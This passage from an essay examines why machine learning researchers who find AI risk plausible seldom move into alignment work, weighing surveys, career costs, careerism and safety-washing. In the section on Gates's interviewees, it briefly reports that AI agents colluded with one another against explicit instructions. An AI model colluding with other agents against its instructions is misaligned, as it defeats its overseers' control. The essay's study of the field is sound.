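Ngo replied that nobody can reliably calculate whether the world would have been better without this work, so he relies on signs that people reasoned badly. But a bad outcome can also follow from an honest mistake or a different starting assumption. One commenter noted that someone who expects AI systems to do most of the remaining alignment research could sincerely see less harm in making those systems more capable. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure* similarly objects to Ngo's broader theory that activist groups tend to bring about the opposite of what they want, and argues that ordinary failures explain most such cases.

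*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's series of essays, suggests that alignment researchers may not have had the power to act very differently. In July 2025, for example, Elon Musk's xAI released a model that matched OpenAI's o3 on an index of general capability. So the race would have continued even if the three companies Ngo discusses had held back.

The discussion changed Ngo's mind on some points. He had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper showing how predictably language models improve with scale, but he withdrew the claim after commenters gave evidence that the paper was delayed by about six months. Someone else pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback. Ngo said this might move him slightly towards seeing the work as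 a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Another commenter suggested that Ngo has incentives too, because his criticisms have probably earned him more respect than his job at OpenAI did.

### When motives matter

Scientists in every field commonly have mixed motives, wanting both to understand something and to get a permanent job. If an engineer who came for the salary finds a reliable way to detect deception, other people can still test it and use it. A broad label also brings in useful people. A statistician who studies overconfident classifiers has skills that alignment researchers need, and they would lose her if they insisted that she fear extinction first. She might become worried later, as Krueger thinks some professors did.

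Motives matter more when they affect which problem a researcher chooses. Suppose one project would make an assistant follow instructions slightly better and has an 80 percent chance of producing a good paper. Another would test whether models hide their aims and has only a 20 percent chance of success, but success would reduce risk ten times as much. The second project has two and a half times the expected benefit (0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A researcher who mainly wants a publication would still choose the first, and readers of the paper wouldn't know that a more useful project had been passed over.

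Motives can also affect what researchers report. Suppose a new safety method does nothing, and its inventor tests it on ten independent benchmarks, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one such improvement is about 40 percent, and an inventor who needs good news for a manager or funder may publish only the favorable results. Readers can worry less about motives if researchers choose their benchmarks in advance and publish every result.

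Company researchers can't always publish their work, even if their motives are good. Marks says he publishes less than he used to. Some of the work is routine, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it. Outsiders who see only the published papers could therefore misjudge what a safety team does.

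### How to measure the scale

None of this evidence tells us what share of the movement is relabelling or careerism. To measure relabelling, a study could compare researchers' papers before and after they adopted the new label:

1. Find each researcher's first paper that presents itself as alignment or safety work.
2. Remove the safety vocabulary from that paper and the next few, then score how similar they are to the researcher's earlier papers. Myers's method of comparing scientists' work with grant calls could be adapted for this.
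3. Calculate the same score over the same years for similar researchers who never adopted the label, because everyone's work changes somewhat over time.

Suppose the similarity between a researcher's earlier and later papers averages 0.6 for researchers who never adopted the alignment label and 0.2 for those known to have changed topic. If those who adopted the label average 0.4, about half of them may have relabelled their old work (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4). The score could be misleading for someone who applies an old tool to a new problem, so experts would also need to compare the research questions in the papers.

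Neither Silva's paper counts nor Lu and colleagues' career data are enough on their own to show how much of the growth since 2023 came from researchers who had changed their work, but a study that combined the two approaches could estimate it.

The date of a researcher's switch is a useful clue to whether careerism motivated it. Someone who joined DeepMind's policy and communications staff in 2018 recalls that colleagues there coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism inspired by science fiction. Supporting safety work became a way to gain status only later. A DeepMind researcher who took up alignment in 2018 therefore probably didn't do so to impress the company. One who switched after supporting safety gained status might have, but AI systems were also stronger by then, which gave researchers more reason to worry.

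Safety-washing is a charge about companies' claims, so independent testers could measure it without guessing at motives. They could run a full set of safety benchmarks on each new model and its predecessor, then compare the results with those the company announced. If a model improved on 12 benchmarks and got worse on 18, but the company published only the 12 improvements, the testers' comparison would show the 18 declines.

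## Why do researchers who find the risk plausible stay where they are?

Most machine learning researchers who say AI safety deserves more effort have not worked on it. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in autumn 2019, all with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML. Sixty-eight percent thought safety research should get more priority from bodies such as companies, universities and governments. Only 15 percent called themselves "very familiar" with it, which the survey illustrated with the example of having worked on the topic. Even if that whole 15 percent wanted more safety research, another 53 percent wanted it without being very familiar with it.

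### How much of the gap needs explaining?

Some of those 68 percent may not have been worried about dangerous AI. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would object to. The 2016 survey used a narrower definition, centred on reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and by Zhang and colleagues' count 47 percent wanted it prioritised more (Grace and colleagues later put the figure at 49 percent). The change of wording could account for part of the rise.

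The question was also about what the whole field should do. Suppose 2 researchers in 100 work on safety, and all 100 agree that the number should be 10. Everyone then wants more safety research, but only eight people need to move, and the other 90 can stay where they are without contradicting themselves. So we should expect a large gap between attitude and action even among sincere people. This doesn't explain why so few of them choose to be among the eight.

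Newer surveys suggest that much of the concern is mild. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Forty-two percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who holds all these views has no obvious reason to change careers.

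*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the University College London survey, which 4,260 researchers completed in the summer of 2024. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When asked what one thing worried them most, 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. Four percent gave answers about alignment and control, and another 3 percent named existential risk.

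O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because such questions treat respondents as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. But their own question can miss concern about extinction, since a researcher who gives it a 10 percent chance might still write "misinformation" if that seems more pressing this year. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits. The benefits give these scientists a reason to continue their work despite the risks.

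Concern has probably grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But researchers can support such a policy and stay where they are while they wait for governments to act.

Safety research has grown too, but most papers at leading machine learning conferences are still on other subjects. In 2019, the year of Zhang and colleagues' survey, 0.3 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about AI safety. At ICLR and ICML, the share among papers accepted in 2026 is 8.3 percent. For AI research as a whole, Semafor reported in 2024 that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated the share at 2 percent. These counts define safety differently from the survey and from each other,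 and many researchers have only added a safety project to their usual work.

Outsiders cannot make the same calculation for the frontier labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but commenters pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic alignment posts that are on a separate site. A bigger problem is that labs seldom publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of published research could be far higher than its share of all their research.

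### What Gates's interviewees said

When Gates asked researchers in early 2022 whether they would work on alignment, 13 of the 55 with a recorded answer were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who declined said it wasn't their problem to address, since their interests, skills and positions lay elsewhere. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and others felt too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

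Gates asked this question less often when an interviewee had dismissed AGI or the risk arguments, so the people who gave these reasons were more likely than the average interviewee to find the risk plausible.

Even interviewees who accepted the arguments may have expected to retire before the risk mattered. Three-quarters of all interviewees thought at some point that AGI would come eventually. Of these, 32 percent expected it within 50 years, 40 percent in 50 to 200 years, and 18 percent in more than 200 years (some gave more than one answer). Seventeen interviewees worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

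Of the reasons interviewees gave for staying, the lack of examples is the one that events have changed most. Gates had none to offer in 2022. In October 2026, Bengio could write that companies had released AI agents that colluded with one another against explicit instructions. If the lack of examples was the real obstacle, some of these interviewees should have moved by now, and emailing them again would show whether they have. If they now give a different reason for staying, the original one probably wasn't what kept them.

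### Leaving it to others

Bengio used to tell himself that if the catastrophic risks were real, other people would find solutions in time. Many of Gates's interviewees thought something similar about AI companies, governments or society at large.

Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma, in which adding people to a group makes each one less likely to act and makes it more likely that nobody does. Suppose each member of a group gains 4 if at least one of them deals with a problem, whoever does so loses 1, and nobody knows what the others will do. Acting and waiting are equally attractive when the chance that all the others wait is one in four. In a group of two, each person therefore has a 25 percent chance of waiting, and the problem goes unsolved about 6 percent of the time. In a group of ten, each has an 86 percent chance of waiting, and the problem goes unsolved 21 percent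 of the time.

The model is only a rough guide, because alignment needs hundreds of people rather than one, and researchers can find out how many already work on it. It still explains how a profession with many concerned people could leave a problem mostly alone. It also suggests that researchers rely on others partly because they overestimate how many people are working on the problem. Someone who assumes that thousands of specialists work on alignment might reconsider on hearing that about 600 people did full-time technical work on catastrophic risks in 2025. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of a sample the number and comparing the two halves' later choices. As the field grows, though, leaving the problem to others becomes more reasonable.

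Researchers seem readier to act on principle when they can see exactly what they would be refusing. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees did sign a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse images for the US military, and Google did not renew the contract. A weapons contract is a specific project with a start date, and an engineer can decline to work on it while keeping the same skills. The danger from AGI comes from general progress, to which each researcher adds a little, so there is often no single project to refuse, and taking up alignment means learning something new.

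### Beliefs that make it easier to stay

Bengio now says motivated reasoning led him to discount the danger for years. In his 2023 essay, he explains that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this gives them the energy to continue. He thinks researchers will tend to brush aside the idea that they may have contributed to something terrible, or look for reassuring arguments.

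But the arguments that reassured him in 2019 were respectable. He expected human-level AI to be far off, and he found the systems in his own laboratory too incompetent to feel threatening. Most of his profession agreed, including many people with no famous career to protect. He also judged his past self after changing his mind, when his old view was bound to look like an excuse. His account is good evidence that he felt uncomfortable and avoided the subject, but it can't show that he would have switched in 2019 if he had reasoned more honestly.

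In Gates's data, the most cited researchers and those at the best universities were somewhat more likely to accept the risk arguments, even though they have the most invested in their present work. This counts against motivated reasoning as a general explanation. If they accepted the arguments because they felt secure, motivated reasoning would be strongest among people whose careers are fragile.

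Bengio warns that such biases affect both sides, including himself. A researcher who has given up a career for alignment would find it painful to learn that the danger was never real. We therefore can't determine which group is reasoning well by comparing the two. A better method would be to follow people whose stake changes for an outside reason, such as their company closing a product line. If they begin to take AI risk more seriously soon after losing that stake, and similar colleagues on surviving teams do not, motivated reasoning had probably kept them from doing so earlier.

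### Resignation

Fatalists can fully accept the danger and still stay, because they think nothing they do will change the outcome. In the earlier formula, they set r, the share of the harm that one more researcher would prevent, to almost zero, which gives the same result as believing the danger is imaginary.

In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described this mood among his former colleagues as an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race between companies will happen and concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can. According to Common Dreams, he also said that many colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that is right, at least some people stay in capabilities work despite being far more afraid than the typical survey respondent.

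Coxon was explaining other people's motives after he had decided to leave, and those people might explain them differently. Many employees of frontier labs also signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, which a thorough fatalist wouldn't bother to do.

Resignation about the race is also an odd reason to avoid alignment research. An engineer who is sure that no company will stop has less reason to protest or lobby, but more reason to work on making the resulting systems controllable. Resignation would keep people out of alignment only if they also thought the technical problem was hopeless or that companies would ignore the solution. Interviewers could easily tell these beliefs apart by asking researchers what would happen if someone found a good alignment method tomorrow.

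Bengio replies to the fatalists that everyone involved has a choice. He recalls that the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison supports his warning about races better than it supports his hope that individuals can stop them.

### What a change of field costs

Researchers who change topic tend to produce work that others cite less. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this across millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper's pivot from 0, if it cited the same mix of journals as its author's earlier work, to 1, if there was no overlap. Among papers from 2020, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots reached the top 5 percent by citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with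 the largest.

Scientists who move far from their earlier research may already have been struggling, which would make the move look more harmful than it was. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied unexpected events that pushed scientists out of an area or pulled them into a new one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. They again found a substantial penalty. It appeared across fields, career stages and funding situations, and it has grown over time.

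The size of the penalty for a move into alignment is hard to judge from this. Suppose a vision researcher has always drawn half of her references from a vision conference and half from NeurIPS. Her first paper on deceptive models takes three-quarters of its references from NeurIPS and the rest from places she has never cited. The overlap is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (√(0.5² + 0.5²) × √(0.75² + 0.25²)) ≈ 0.67,

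so her pivot is about 0.33, a fairly modest one. She may nevertheless know almost nothing about deception. A measure based on where papers appear misses much of the distance between topics that share a conference. A reviewer of an earlier draft raised a related concern about using journals instead of fields, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The same reviewer thought that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. Someone who switches into a fast-growing subject may write a few weak papers and then some very good ones.

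*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers in more and less specialised periods. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with about 25 percent more citations per paper. The benefit was smaller for experienced and prolific researchers, though specialising did no harm at any career stage. If machine learning is similar, a junior researcher loses more by leaving a speciality than an established one does. That may help explain Lu and colleagues' finding that the computer scientists most likely to move into AI were mid-career and fairly productive.

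A worried researcher might happily give up citations for a better chance of preventing a catastrophe, but losing expertise also makes the new work less valuable, so it both raises C and lowers r. In the earlier example of a near date for human-level AI, p was 45 percent, H × r was 20 and C was 5, which made V +4. If the researcher is only half as useful outside their speciality, H × r falls to 10 and V becomes −0.5, even before we count the damage to their reputation. This is a good reason to stay, even for someone who believes the danger is real and close.

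### No problem within reach

The interested people Gates interviewed often wanted a specific question that suited their skills. A researcher who has spent ten years on optimisation can't do much with the advice to "work on alignment". Some researchers would have to start with the basics, since a third of respondents to Field's survey had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

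But lists of problems already existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, three years before most of Zhang and colleagues' respondents said they wanted more safety research, and safety papers remained rare until 2023. A list may fail because it doesn't tell a particular researcher which problem to choose or whether that problem is still open. The rapid growth of interpretability and alignment training suggests that researchers do take up safety problems when they can apply familiar tools to models they can run.

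As with grant calls, alignment problems close to researchers' existing work attract more people but change what those people work on less. An optimisation specialist can answer a good alignment question with one paper on the stability of preference training, then return to optimisation the following month.

### Disapproving colleagues, or absent ones

Recent surveys don't support the idea that fear of colleagues' opinions is a major barrier to alignment work today, though Krueger remembers mockery before 2016. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Even in 2019, when extinction was still an awkward topic, most of the profession wanted more safety research, broadly defined.

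Researchers may still believe that their colleagues disapprove of safety work, particularly work on extinction rather than reliability. A survey could check this by asking people for their own view and their guess at the views of the rest of their department. If 17 percent think safety work wastes time but the average guess is 50 percent, publishing the true figure might help correct the impression. Even a few people who disapprove can badly damage a researcher's career, though, if one of them is a supervisor or sits on a hiring committee.

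Researchers may stay where they are more because they have no colleagues in alignment than because their colleagues are hostile to it. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* found that scholars were more likely to start on a topic when more of their contacts already worked on it. By design, their earlier joint work had been about other subjects. Prolific and influential authors were the most likely to draw a coauthor in. People also choose collaborators who share their interests, so some would have taken up the topic anyway.

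If contacts do matter, a small field will grow slowly at first. Suppose 2 percent of researchers work on safety and someone has 20 coauthors chosen at random. The chance that none of the 20 works on safety is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. If the share rises to 8 percent, the chance falls to 19 percent. Real coauthors cluster by topic, so many people would remain isolated for longer than they would with random coauthors. Even so, a researcher who found the risk plausible in 2019 and probably had no colleague to ask about it quite possibly has one today.

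### The case for staying

Everything so far treats staying as a failure that needs a cause, but a well-informed researcher can find the risk plausible and rightly decide not to switch. A plausible danger can still be unlikely, and a decision to work on it depends on several further claims. Here are the answers that one such researcher might give:

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true |
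|---|---|
| AI that could escape human control arrives during my career | 50% |
| Companies will not make it safe as part of normal development | 40% |
| Alignment research done now can solve the problem | 30% |

A researcher can find each of three claims plausible and still think the chance that all three are true is only 6 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). A single researcher's contribution is a small fraction of that.

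Few researchers switch, and there are serious arguments for staying. Companies have already made preference training a normal part of product development, and they may do the same with later alignment methods. If so, a separate effort adds little. The opposite view, that alignment may be impossible to solve in time, also favours staying out. Someone who believes that should perhaps campaign for a halt, as Coxon does, or work on a different problem that can be solved.

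Some researchers may also do more good where they are. If one person uses machine learning to design vaccines and another uses it to make advertisements more eye-catching, and both would be equally useful in alignment, the world loses far less when the second one moves. The vaccine designer could be right to stay even if they fear AI more than any of their colleagues do. Researchers can also help without switching. A professor can supervise a student's alignment project, and a well-paid engineer can donate enough to support someone better suited to the work, though experienced supervisors seem to be scarcer than money.

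A critic could accept the 6 percent and still object to the conclusion, because few people would board an aeroplane with a 6 percent chance of crashing, and here the loss could include everyone. Bengio makes a similar point with a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. His attitude suits someone deciding how to prepare for a danger, even if Fermi's suits a scientist deciding what to assert.

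Szilard's rule supports spending much more on alignment as a society, which most of the 2019 respondents wanted for safety research, but it doesn't imply that any particular person should change jobs. Whether a given vaccine designer should move still depends on r and C. The case for staying is therefore strongest for people whose current work is valuable and whose skills don't suit alignment work. It is much weaker for a language-model researcher whose tools would transfer directly and whose present job speeds up the development of the systems that worry them.

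A good reason for staying and a comforting excuse can sound the same. One way to tell them apart is to ask researchers to write down what would change their minds, then check back in five years. Bengio's main reason for waiting was that human-level AI seemed remote, and he changed his work within months of giving up that belief. If someone gives the same reason and promptly finds another when it stops holding, the first was probably not why they stayed.

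### What a grant, a problem list or a mentor could change

Practical help can remove only some of these barriers.

| Why the researcher stays | What might change it |
|---|---|
| Can't pay for students, computing or time to retrain | A grant |
| Knows no alignment question that suits their skills | A problem list, or a mentor who helps to choose |
| Feels unqualified | A mentor and a short joint project |
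| Has no contacts in the field | A mentor, especially one whom others respect |
| Would lose expertise and reputation | A long grant could cover the slow years, but would not restore the expertise |
| Assumes that others have the problem in hand | A change of belief about how many people work on it |
| Thinks nothing can be done | A change of belief, perhaps after a visible success in alignment |
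| Thinks AGI is remote, or that companies will solve alignment anyway | A change of belief about AI |
| Has more valuable work to do | Nothing, unless that judgement is wrong |

In Gates's interviews, 13 people were interested but said they needed knowledge, a problem to work on or incentives. Practical help could most obviously have led these people to switch, and a mentor might also have persuaded some of those who felt unqualified. But none of the 13 later reported doing something new at work, so the obstacles people name in conversation may not be the ones that stop them.

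Funding may also change what researchers believe. If they avoid thinking about the risk because accepting it would mean giving up their work, a funded alternative could make the risk less painful to accept, even without any new argument. A funder could test for this by asking a group of uncommitted researchers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, offering a random half of them a guaranteed two-year post in alignment, and asking everyone again a month later, before anyone has started work. If the estimates rise more among those with an offer, fear of losing their work had probably helped keep their estimates low.
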